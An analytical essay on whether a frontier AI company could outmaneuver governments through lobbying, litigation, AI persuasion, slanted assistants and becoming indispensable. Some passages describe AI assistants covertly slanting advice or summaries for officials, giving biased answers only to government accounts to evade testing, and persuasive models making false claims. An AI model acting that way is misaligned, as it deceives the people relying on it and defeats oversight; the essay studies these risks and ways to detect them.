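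AI makes memos cheaper to draft, but senators have no more time to read them. If every interest group can produce excellent memos, staff will probably rely even more on people they already trust. This limits frontier companies less than most firms because their chief executives already have access to the White House, although their rivals have it too.

Cheap AI could also weaken Stigler's argument. A household won't spend an evening fighting a $2 loss, but a consumer group could have an AI read every bill and alert millions of members for very little money. The company would keep its advantage only if its own AI were much better than the one its opponents could buy (premise 3). Even that might not be enough, because finding a suspicious exemption in a published bill is probably easier than designing one that nobody notices. But opponents would need time to look, and Congress sometimes votes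 on bills of a thousand pages or more within a day or two of publishing the final text. A company with AI good enough to hide an exemption would do best to add it to that final text.

### Whether the record amounts to capture

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence of intent is strong. The companies and their investors have said openly which laws they want and have paid to get them. The evidence on the public interest is weaker, because people who want safe AI disagree about whether one federal law would be better than many state laws. A modest definition of the public interest might still win wide agreement, for instance that someone other than the developer should test the most dangerous models and that the developer should not be free to ignore the result.

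By that standard, federal policy fell short in late 2026, but it is harder to show that the companies moved it away from the public interest. Trump revoked President Biden's reporting rules in his first week back in office, as he had promised in his campaign, and his administration wanted to beat China regardless of what the companies said. The shelved draft order comes closest to proof. It would show the companies' influence if the final order were weaker in ways that the industry had asked for and the White House would not have chosen anyway, but White House officials had raised the same concern as the industry.

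Policy in the states and Congress mostly went against what Leading the Future wanted. California and New York passed their laws, the Senate rejected the ten-year ban almost unanimously, and Hashim expects the next Congress to pass tougher standards with narrower pre-emption. This record does not meet the standard for capture. Capture is most plausible in the unpublished framework and in the standards the companies are writing for themselves, which few voters will hear about.

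Even proof of regulatory capture would not show that a company had outmaneuvered the government, because officials knew who was asking for pre-emption, who paid for the campaigns and who took part in the September discussions. To outmaneuver them, a company would have to get something past them that they did not understand. The long federal AI bill that Congress may write in 2027 would be its best opportunity yet.

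## AI in lawsuits and legal strategy

After Congress passes a law, a company can still dispute its meaning in court. Lawsuits rarely give a company a permanent advantage, but they can give it time, which may be what it needs most during an intelligence explosion.

### What better lawyers could win

A company's AI could trace every definition in a statute to the duties that depend on it, and find conduct that lawmakers meant to ban but didn't. In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) consider an extreme version of this. A legal zero-day, named after undiscovered software flaws, is an undiscovered flaw in the law that disrupts government as soon as someone points it out and takes weeks or months to repair.

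Sadler and Sherburn's main example is Australia, whose 1901 constitution bars dual citizens from parliament. In 2017 several members, including the deputy prime minister, turned out to hold a second citizenship. Sadler and Sherburn write that this paralyzed normal government for about 18 months. That seems overstated. The deputy prime minister lost his seat only after the High Court ruled against him, and he won it back within weeks. Parliament also legalized same-sex marriage that December. Still, a similar flaw in the law that set up an AI regulator could put all the regulator's orders in doubt just when they mattered.

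A company can also choose where to sue. It can usually sue a federal agency in the district where it has its headquarters, and it can move its headquarters. In a few Texas courthouses, a single judge hears nearly all civil cases, so a company that sues there largely chooses its judge. The company could then rehearse its arguments with AI. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) tested whether AI models could imitate the questions that individual justices ask at hearings. The questions seemed realistic, but they were less varied than real ones and the models tended toward flattery, so a lawyer who practiced with them might be unprepared for a hostile judge.

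Corporate structure can also confuse regulators. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International had its holding company in Luxembourg, a main subsidiary in the Cayman Islands and its managers in London, and no single regulator saw the whole bank. It kept up a huge fraud for years before regulators in several countries shut it down on the same day in July 1991. An AI company could similarly put its model weights, data centers and researchers in separate firms. Lawmakers can anticipate the simplest version of this, and California's SB 53 already combines the revenue of affiliated firms when determining which developers are large. Contracts could also make a company harder to shut down. If it had promised hospitals uninterrupted service, a judge asked to shut down its models would have to consider the patients.

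### An enforcement action, stage by stage

Suppose a federal law requires companies to report their most capable internal models and lets the Commerce Department ask a court to stop the use of any unreported one. Officials suspect a company is hiding such a model. The invented figures below show how many months each stage might take.

| Stage | Ordinary lawyers on both sides | Only the company has superhuman legal AI | Both sides have it |
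|---|---|---|---|
| Officials demand records | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Officials study them and decide to sue | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Judge rules on a preliminary injunction | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Evidence and trial | 18 | 20 | 12 |
| Appeal | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 40 | 50 | 28 |

Agencies usually have to ask a judge to enforce their demands for records. The company's AI could object to every item within an hour, propose a narrower search, and then hand over ten million pages with only a few relevant ones among them. Sending that many pages works only while officials have to read them without AI. The AI's speed can also hurt the company, because a judge who knows it can search the company's files overnight has little reason to grant three more months.

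The third stage matters most. A preliminary injunction is a court order to do something, or to stop doing it, while the case is still going on. If the judge grants it, the company has to stop using the model in month 12 with ordinary lawyers, or in month 19 if it alone has the better AI. If research were running ten times as fast, those seven extra months would bring almost six years of progress at the old rate. If the judge refuses, the company can keep using the model until the trial ends, which is 18 months later even with ordinary lawyers. The judge's decision is therefore worth more to the company than all the delay its AI could create beforehand.

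An injunction normally stays in force during an appeal unless a court agrees to suspend it. A company that loses at trial therefore has to persuade a court to do so quickly if it is to benefit from the ten or eleven months the appeal takes. Antitrust cases against dominant firms have often lasted longer than this whole example, but in many of them the firm could operate as before until the case ended.

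### How good AI is at legal work

AI already improves the work of people with legal training. LawNext (2025), a legal technology news site, describes a trial led by Daniel Schwarcz and Sam Manning. In it, 127 law students completed six realistic assignments using OpenAI's o1-preview, a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or no AI. Both tools substantially improved the quality of work on four of the six assignments and raised productivity by 50% to 130% on most. LawNext (2025) reported in October that four AI products, including ordinary ChatGPT, were more accurate than lawyers in a test of legal research.

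Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* describes a blind test in which 16 professors compared answers to students' questions about contract law. They preferred the AI's answer to another professor's in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. But explaining contract law to a student is much easier than persuading a judge while an opponent argues back.

AI is still far from handling longer legal tasks on its own. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 research questions with objective answers, written by practicing attorneys. An answer passed only if it met every criterion and all its sources checked out. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9% of the questions, though it earned 85.4% of the available partial credit. By August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 55.3%, according to Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*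 (2026).

The Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal AI company Harvey, is closer to a law firm's daily work. In one task, the AI reviews the contracts of a company that is about to be bought and writes a report for the buyer's team. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, report that the best pass rate rose from about 7% in May 2026 to 25% in October. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) reports a best pass rate of 27.1% in November, by Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which met 96.3% of the individual criteria. The pass rate is much lower because a model must meet every criterion to pass a task. If a task had 35 criteria and a model had a 96.3% chance of meeting each, it would pass only about 27% of the time. A good lawyer could probably fix most such work quickly, but the leaderboard doesn't show how often human lawyers would pass.

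The ranking also counts against the argument that a company could win. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, one of the strongest general models, passed 5% of the tasks, while Meta's Muse Ember passed 25% at 12 cents per task. A company that leads in AI research does not necessarily lead in legal work, and a government agency could afford Muse Ember.

Finding flaws in statutes is the skill that would help a company most, and the public evidence on it is old. Sadler and Sherburn had lawyers plant serious flaws in real legislation, for instance by slightly changing a definition so that the law no longer covered conduct it was meant to ban. The best of six models from mid-2025 found 10% of them, with a margin of error larger than the score. Today's models would very likely do better. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reported that a model had come up with an apparently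 new way to reduce American taxes.

### Invented cases and the judges who find them

Courts have mostly dealt with AI because of its mistakes. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of decisions about material that AI invented, usually citations of cases that don't exist. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, some 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill (2026), a legal AI vendor, reports that the count had reached 2,184 by October 10, 2026, including 1,492 American decisions.

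Many people who represent themselves receive only a warning for false citations. Lawyers often pay a few thousand dollars, but the penalty can be much worse. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York case that a federal judge ended because of a lawyer's false citations. Public officials also make this mistake. Charlotin records that in May 2026 Georgia's highest court vacated a trial court's order in a case where both the prosecutor and the judge had relied on invented authorities.

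These numbers count only the errors that courts noticed, so they don't measure how often AI makes them. The best systems now make few. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* gives no credit for a task if the system invents something that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 did this about three times per hundred tasks, and Meta's Muse Wonder Full about 62 times. A frontier company could check every citation before filing, so invented cases would hardly stop it. But judges have become suspicious. Amir (2026), in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, reports that one judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI to argue it.

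Clients with a lot at stake still pay for human lawyers. Zhang and colleagues, who work for a firm that publishes legal benchmarks, found that revenue at the 100 largest American law firms grew 13% in 2025, even though hours at the large firms they could track barely rose. There was also no clear sign that companies had begun to hire more in-house lawyers.

### When a better argument changes the result

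If the law is clear, a better argument mostly affects how long the case takes and what it costs. In a randomized trial published in 2012, James Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak studied people in Massachusetts in disputes over unemployment benefits, most of whom would probably have won without help. An offer of free representation by Harvard law students had no detectable effect on whether they won, but it made their cases take longer.

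Better-looking legal documents don't necessarily help the people who file them. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied federal complaints by people without lawyers and used signs in the text to flag those that AI had probably helped to write. The flagged complaints cited far more authorities, yet courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. This may be because people with weak cases are more likely to use AI. Even so, self-represented plaintiffs filed about 55% more cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release than before, and a company that wants delay benefits from overloaded courts even if other litigants cause the overload.

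Argument matters more when the law is unclear. Supreme Court justice Harry Blackmun graded the lawyers who appeared before him, and Timothy Johnson and colleagues (2006) found that justices were more likely to vote for the side with the better grade, even after accounting for ideology and other influences. Companies also have a better chance than they used to in disputes with agencies over unclear statutes, because federal judges have had to decide for themselves what such a statute means since 2024. Before then, they accepted an agency's reasonable reading.

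AI is also weaker where the law is unclear. Drozdov and colleagues found that models passed 20.4% of questions that required reconciling several or conflicting authorities, compared with 29.9% of the rest. Their benchmark leaves out questions with no objective answer, so it does not cover the hardest disputes. A company with AI that was superhuman at unclear law might win a good share of close cases, but a judge could still prefer the other side's weaker brief.

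### What the government can do in reply

Officials can use the same tools. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes to check each request for a judgment against a debtor who has not replied. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted with the court, found that 4% of 188 granted requests had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment altogether. When 66 law students reviewed such cases, those using an AI assistant that quoted the relevant documents were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. The gain is modest, but much of an investigator's work is reading long files for missing evidence.

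*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) suggests that governments could test every new law for loopholes before anyone exploits them, though its prototype still needed people to translate the law into formal rules. The larger problem comes from the companies that supply the AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that developers could direct AI agents to enforce some laws and ignore others to suit their business. An agency investigating a frontier company should therefore not depend on that company's model to read the evidence.

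Congress can also change a law that the company has mastered, even in the middle of a lawsuit. In 2012 it passed a statute to let victims of terrorism collect money from Iran's central bank in a single pending case, which the statute identified by docket number. The Supreme Court upheld it in 2016. Congress has wide latitude to make such changes, though it cannot reopen a final judgment or punish a named company without a trial.

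Courts give the executive the most benefit of the doubt on national security. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar near whales, largely because it trusted the officers' account of what their training required. TikTok had excellent lawyers but failed to overturn a 2024 law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. TikTok had to bring its challenge in one appeals court in Washington, because the law allowed no other. It lost there in December 2024 and in the Supreme Court on January 17, 2025, a week after the hearing. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement, which gave TikTok the time it had failed to win in court.

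### When the state acts first

When a government acts before going to court, delay helps the government instead of the company. On the evening of April 8, 1952, President Truman announced that he was seizing the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies' lawyers reached a federal judge's home about half an hour after the speech. Even superhuman lawyers could hardly have saved more than that half hour. A judge refused to intervene the next day, another ruled for the companies on April 29, and an appeals court put that ruling on hold. The Supreme Court ended the seizure on June 2.

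The steel companies won completely, and very quickly by legal standards, but the government still held their mills for eight weeks. The companies got back much the same mills, whereas a frontier AI company that couldn't use its computers for eight weeks would lose most of a three-month lead. Companies do sue over such measures, and Anthropic's disputes with Washington led to rulings in August and September 2026. But a company trying to protect a short lead needs the court to act within days.

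In an ordinary dispute, superhuman legal work might gain a company several months, sometimes a year or two, and save it a lot in fines and fees. In an emergency, it would probably do little to protect the company once officials had acted. It could help more before they act, because officials usually ask their own lawyers whether an order will survive in court. If the company's arguments made those lawyers doubtful enough, the officials might wait for more evidence, giving the company extra weeks without a lawsuit.

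## Whether AI could persuade officials and voters

A company has less need for lawsuits if officials and voters already want what it wants. Persuasion is one of the four skills in premise 2, but people who worry about persuasive AI often treat three claims as one. The claims are that AI could shift the average opinion of a large group, that it could change a particular decision-maker's mind about a subject that person knows well, and that it could win lasting loyalty, so that people keep doing what the AI's owner asks. Experiments strongly support the first claim, but there is much less evidence for the other two.

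### What happens when people argue with AI

In the largest experiments so far, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, spent about nine minutes chatting with a model that tried to change their rating, then rated it again. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, more than 42,000 people took part, and their ratings moved by around 10 points on average compared with a control group. When the researchers contacted some of them a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

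Changing people's minds about candidates is harder. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president. Support for the model's candidate rose by two to three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that lasted a month. AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* reports that likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved 3.9 points toward Harris, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, where most voters probably had weaker opinions.

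Later models also did better than advertisements in a direct comparison. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. In one test, a conversation with AI raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, so these figures are probably much larger than any lasting effect.

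AI has also beaten expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. In another test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by less than 7. But in a follow-up survey five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

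### Many facts, some of them false

AI might be more persuasive when it has personal information about its audience. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, gender, politics and a few other details, it was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the debates where the two differed in persuasiveness. Without those details, it was not clearly more persuasive than a human.

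Other experiments found much smaller gains from personal information. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, it added less than half a point on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Personal details may have mattered more in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues because GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at a time and had to choose its argument well.

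Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. However, Chen and colleagues found that the same instruction made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

Training also made chatbots more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on past conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. That weakens premise 3, because a company with the best AI overall may not have the only highly persuasive AI.

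The methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The errors seem to be a side effect of these methods, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. A model that makes more than twenty claims in a short chat may run out of accurate ones. Participants in the 2026 experiments were almost completely unable to tell when claims were false.

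*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that telling models to be accurate made them far less able to promote conspiracy theories. But the company that owns a model can leave out that instruction.

In these experiments, AI was superhuman mainly in how much it could write. It answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

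Larger models are only modestly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using a hundred times more computing power than the leading models of early 2025 would add about three points to a model's persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by more than that because of their training alone, so better training could bring larger gains. These results don't suggest that somewhat better models could persuade anyone of anything, though an AI with a much deeper understanding of people might still find methods that nobody has tested.

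### What a few points mean in an election

The experimenters paid people to talk about politics with AI, but a campaign has to get voters' attention first, which Simon considers harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that persuading a voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful but would not transform elections, especially if both sides have it.

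Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were superhuman at persuasion in practice, its effects should already be visible, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use it, but finds no evidence of them. American campaigns tried AI text messages before the 2026 midterms, sometimes to persuade voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). An effect of one point would be very hard to detect in a real election, so the lack of evidence counts mostly against large effects. It also gives some reason to doubt that AI's success in tests of political skill will carry over to politics.

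A company with a popular assistant already has people's attention. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that about half of American adults use chatbots, and that some chatbots have recommended candidates. The best test of what a slanted assistant could do is Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, support for the policy had shifted by about one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

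Kalla concludes that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. That seems right for any one user, but a popular assistant reaches so many people that even a very small effect could matter. The change in a candidate's vote share is the share of voters reached multiplied by the shift among them. The winning margin changes by twice as much, because each voter who switches sides subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other.

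The example below uses an election with ten million voters and two candidates. In one case, an open campaign gets 10% of voters to talk to its AI. In the other, 40% of voters use a slanted assistant, and half of those users initially oppose the candidate it favors.

| Case | Voters it could move | Shift among them | Voters who switch | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open campaign, right away | 10% | 3 points | 30,000 | 0.6 points |
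| Open campaign, a month later | 10% | 1 point | 10,000 | 0.2 points |
| Slanted assistant | 20% | 1 point | 20,000 | 0.4 points |

Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about 0.24 percentage points, so an effect of 0.4 points could decide a close race. The table's figures are on the high side, however, because a three-point move on a preference scale does not mean 3% of people change their vote, and people are probably more attached to a candidate than to an economic policy. A company would also need the race to be close and the winner to do what it wanted afterwards.

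An AI company could try to influence an election without changing anyone's mind, by having its assistant remind mainly one party's supporters to vote. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook encouraged about 60 million users to vote, and Robert Bond and colleagues later estimated that this produced 340,000 additional votes.

### Attachment and obedience

AI can persuade people briefly without winning their loyalty. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the charity participants another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on what they gave. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a two-wave experiment with 1,968 people, found that GPT-4 could make people less sure of their political views but not more sure. If that is true more generally, AI is better at spreading doubt than at creating devoted followers,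 though doubt may be enough for a company that only needs officials to delay acting.

Some people become attached to an AI assistant. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. But their attachment led these users to pressure the company rather than obey it.

Companies that mobilize their users can also provoke the officials they want to influence. In March 2024, TikTok urged its American users to call Congress about a bill that could ban the app, and their calls flooded congressional offices. A House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day, and the full House passed it six days later.

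### A minister who knows the subject

An average shift in belief is little help in predicting what one person will decide. Suppose a minister will restrict a company's model only if at least 50% convinced that it is dangerous. A five-point drop changes the decision if the minister starts at 52%, but not at 80%. The minister will also hear from civil servants, rival companies and political opponents, many of whom have spent years on the subject.

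Knowledge seems to offer some protection. In the 2026 experiments, AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The difference is small, but a well-informed survey participant knows far less than a minister about the ministry's own work. Salvi and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage for GPT-4 on topics where people had strong opinions, though they had too few debates to rule one out. None of these experiments tested senior officials, so any claim about persuading them is an extrapolation.

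An executive could use AI to prepare for a meeting with the minister but would still have to speak at human speed. The elite debaters improved by only one point after about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, and that gain could have been chance. The company could instead send a written brief with as many facts as it likes, but a conversation with AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a short text the AI had written. The company would therefore do best if the minister talked to its AI directly.

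### When officials ask for advice

Some senior politicians already ask AI for advice. In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often used AI tools, including ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat, for a second opinion. *New Scientist* obtained records that year showing that Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. OpenAI sells AI to businesses, so it has an interest in how ChatGPT answers such questions.

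Advice may influence people more than argument does, because people who ask for it often have no opinion yet and want to act on the answer. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) let some of about 4,000 Americans talk to an AI about inflation for up to five minutes. The advice changed how their expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of the economy largely unchanged. In the trial of covertly biased agents described earlier, most people also chose what their agent favored. In Kalla's study, by contrast, the chatbot argued against opinions that people already held.

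A slanted assistant might therefore influence officials most on technical questions. An official who asks for a summary of a four-hundred-page bill may never learn of an exemption that the summary leaves out. The assistant would not have to persuade the official. Slanting summaries this way would be a mild form of the secret loyalty that Forethought fears, and it could help the company shape the rules without officials noticing.

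### How slanted advice might come to light

A crude slant in an AI's answers is easy to notice. In May 2025, xAI's assistant, Grok, began answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed within hours, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions.

Detecting subtler slant would take systematic testing. Officials could ask several companies' assistants the same question, or ask one assistant about a rule that would hurt the company that made it and then about the same rule applied to a rival. They would have to repeat each test many times. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions? (2026)*, which tests AI on the work of Romanian legislators, notes that models simulating political behavior are sensitive to how a question is worded and can give different answers when asked again.

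Rival assistants would help most when only one company's product is slanted. If every developer wanted weak regulation, their assistants might all leave out the same objection. A company could also give slanted answers only to government accounts, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during official tests, so officials would have to run the tests from their own accounts. Even if they found a slant, it might be hard to prove who was responsible. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes how political campaigns are learning to shape what chatbots say about candidates. A company could therefore blame outsiders for a slant it had introduced itself.

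Warning people that an AI is biased only partly protects them from being persuaded by it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) warned some of their 2,144 participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest warning made the conversation 28% less persuasive. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* that labeling a message as AI-generated made no difference to its persuasiveness in an experiment with over 1,500 Americans.

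In experiments by Costello and colleagues, AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories, and a later correction reversed that belief. Officials who discovered that an AI assistant had misled them could probably change their minds just as easily, but by then they might already have passed a law or signed a contract.

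## Acting first and becoming indispensable

A company has less need to persuade officials if it can change the situation before they decide, and then make the change slow and expensive to undo. For example, a signed contract can stay in force after officials change their minds about it, because getting out of it takes time and money. Premise 5 rests largely on such obstacles.

### How a fait accompli works

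The idea comes from the study of territorial disputes. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, explains that the side that moves first forces its adversary to accept the new situation or bear the burden of reversing it. A country that threatens to take an island has to start a fight to get it, but once its troops are there, the other country has to start the fight.

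Such acts work best when they are small. Political scientist Dan Altman found that large conquests have become rarer since 1945, but that states still seize small regions and then try to avoid a war (Dickey Center, *Dan Altman*, 2026). Whoever moves first may misjudge how far the other side will go to reverse the act. When Argentina's generals took the Falkland Islands in April 1982, they did not expect Britain to send a fleet 8,000 miles to get them back. Britain did, and it retook the islands in about ten weeks.

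A government deciding whether to reverse a company's action faces a similar calculation. Suppose officials think a ban on a product would prevent $5 billion of harm, and losing the product would cost each user $20. With 50 million users, the ban would cost $1 billion and be worthwhile. If the number of users doubles every three months, the ban would cost more than it saves after about seven months, before most agencies could write a rule. The result changes if the harm grows with the number of users, as it would with fraud. Rapid growth therefore protects a company best when the danger comes from something other than the product, such as a secret internal model funded by the product's revenue.

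### Weights, users and contracts

Publishing a model's weights is the quickest way for an AI company to present its government with a fait accompli, and the hardest to reverse. Someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model in March 2023, about a week after Meta announced it. Two senators complained to Meta in June, but by then anyone who wanted a copy could get one. A company that published its weights on purpose would also give the model to its rivals, so it would satisfy premise 5 by giving up premise 3. A company might do this to defeat a coming ban on open models, but it would be a poor way to gain power over the state.

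A mass-market product takes longer to establish, but the company keeps control of it. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and lawmakers were still negotiating it when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They had to add rules for general-purpose models, and by the time those rules began to apply in August 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Regulators can still act early. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for four weeks while it added privacy notices and age checks. Italy could do this without much disruption partly because few people yet needed ChatGPT for their jobs.

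Supplying a system that agencies build into their work is the slowest of these methods, but probably the most useful to a company that wants influence over the government. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of their AI for $1. Software firms often discount to win customers, so we can't infer the two companies' intentions from the price. But within a year, an agency may have retrained its staff, connected its databases and rewritten its procedures around one product. Switching would then be expensive even if the contract let the agency cancel at any time.

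This kind of dependence can build up through salami tactics, in steps too small for anyone to resist. Each government office signs a sensible contract, and nobody decides that the whole department should rely on one supplier. Novelly (2026), in *SpaceX congressional scrutiny looms*, reports that Congress may look into how the US military came to rely so heavily on Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company.

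### Why governments protect firms they need

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business holds a privileged position in any market economy. Company managers decide how many people to hire and where to build, and voters punish governments when those decisions go badly. Officials can forbid a company to do something, but they generally can't order it to invest, so they have to offer inducements, often before any lobbyist asks. Hans Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* finds the same relationship between Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla built a factory.

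Lindblom was writing about business as a whole. A single firm can usually fail without much harm, because competitors take over its customers. A frontier company would acquire the privileged position for itself only if so much of the economy ran on its models that trouble at the company would harm the whole economy. Even then, the position would mostly protect the company from measures that might interrupt its service, and would not give its leaders the right to command anyone.

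Large banks were in roughly this situation in 2008. Governments rescued most of them because they feared what a collapse would do to everyone else, but they attached conditions:

| Firm | What the state provided | What the state took in return |
|---|---|---|
| AIG, an American insurer | An initial $85 billion loan | 79.9% of the company and a new chief executive |
| Nine large American banks | $125 billion in capital | Preferred shares paying 5%, later 9%; the right to buy stock; limits on pay and dividends |
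| Royal Bank of Scotland | £45.5 billion in capital | A stake that reached 84%; the chief executive's departure; lending targets |
| Lehman Brothers | No rescue | Nothing, and the bank went bankrupt |

On October 13, 2008, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson summoned the heads of nine American banks and pressed them all to take government capital. They agreed that day, including some who said they didn't need it. Duck of Minerva's *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* explains that such banks could hardly refuse because the biggest of them earned most of their money in the United States, so they depended on the American authorities as much as the authorities depended on them. In Britain, HSBC earned most of its profits abroad and took no government capital.

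Four years later, HSBC's size protected it in another way. The bank admitted that it had failed to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through it, and paid $1.9 billion in a settlement that avoided a trial. Republican staff of a House committee later concluded that Justice Department leaders had overruled prosecutors who wanted to charge the bank, partly because the leaders feared that charges would harm the financial system. An AI company that hospitals and banks relied on might expect similar leniency.

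A company might not have to ask for government support. Woll (2016) compared bank rescues across countries and found that finance had the most power where banks did not act collectively, which left the government to carry the burden of stabilizing the economy. An indispensable AI company could likewise benefit from not helping officials prepare to do without it.

### Growing first and changing the law later

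Banks became too big to fail over decades, but some technology companies have deliberately tried to reach that position within a few years. Pollman and Barry's *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017) gives that name to a line of business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. The company enters a legal gray area, grows "too big to ban" before regulators respond, and rallies its users if regulators then try to ban it. Well-funded, scalable and highly connected firms do this best, especially against state and local laws.

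Uber, the ride-hailing company, is the best-known example. In July 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, wanted to limit the number of new ride-hailing cars. Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app that showed riders long waits or no cars, and it urged them to write to the city. City Hall dropped the plan within about a week. The city passed a cap in 2018, but it only stopped the number of cars from growing. In Austin, Uber and its rival Lyft lost a 2016 referendum on fingerprint checks for drivers and left the city. A year later the Texas legislature overrode Austin's rules, and both companies returned.

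*Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter) follows Uber through American cities, state legislatures and courts, and concludes that its politics did not fit existing models of regulation. Most of what Uber did also does not meet the definition of outmaneuvering a government, because city officials could see it happening. But *The New York Times* revealed in 2017 that Uber had used software called Greyball to identify inspectors, in Portland and elsewhere, and show them cars that did not exist. This comes closer to the definition, because it secretly kept officials from gathering evidence while the company grew.

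A frontier company has far more money and users than Uber had in 2015. But Uber mostly faced city councils, which state legislatures could overrule. No higher government can overrule the federal government, although Congress can overrule an agency.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is the closest real case of a company controlling something an army needs to fight. Ukraine's forces have used it since the first days of the Russian invasion in 2022. SpaceX could affect the war without superior intelligence, because it could limit the service from its own offices.

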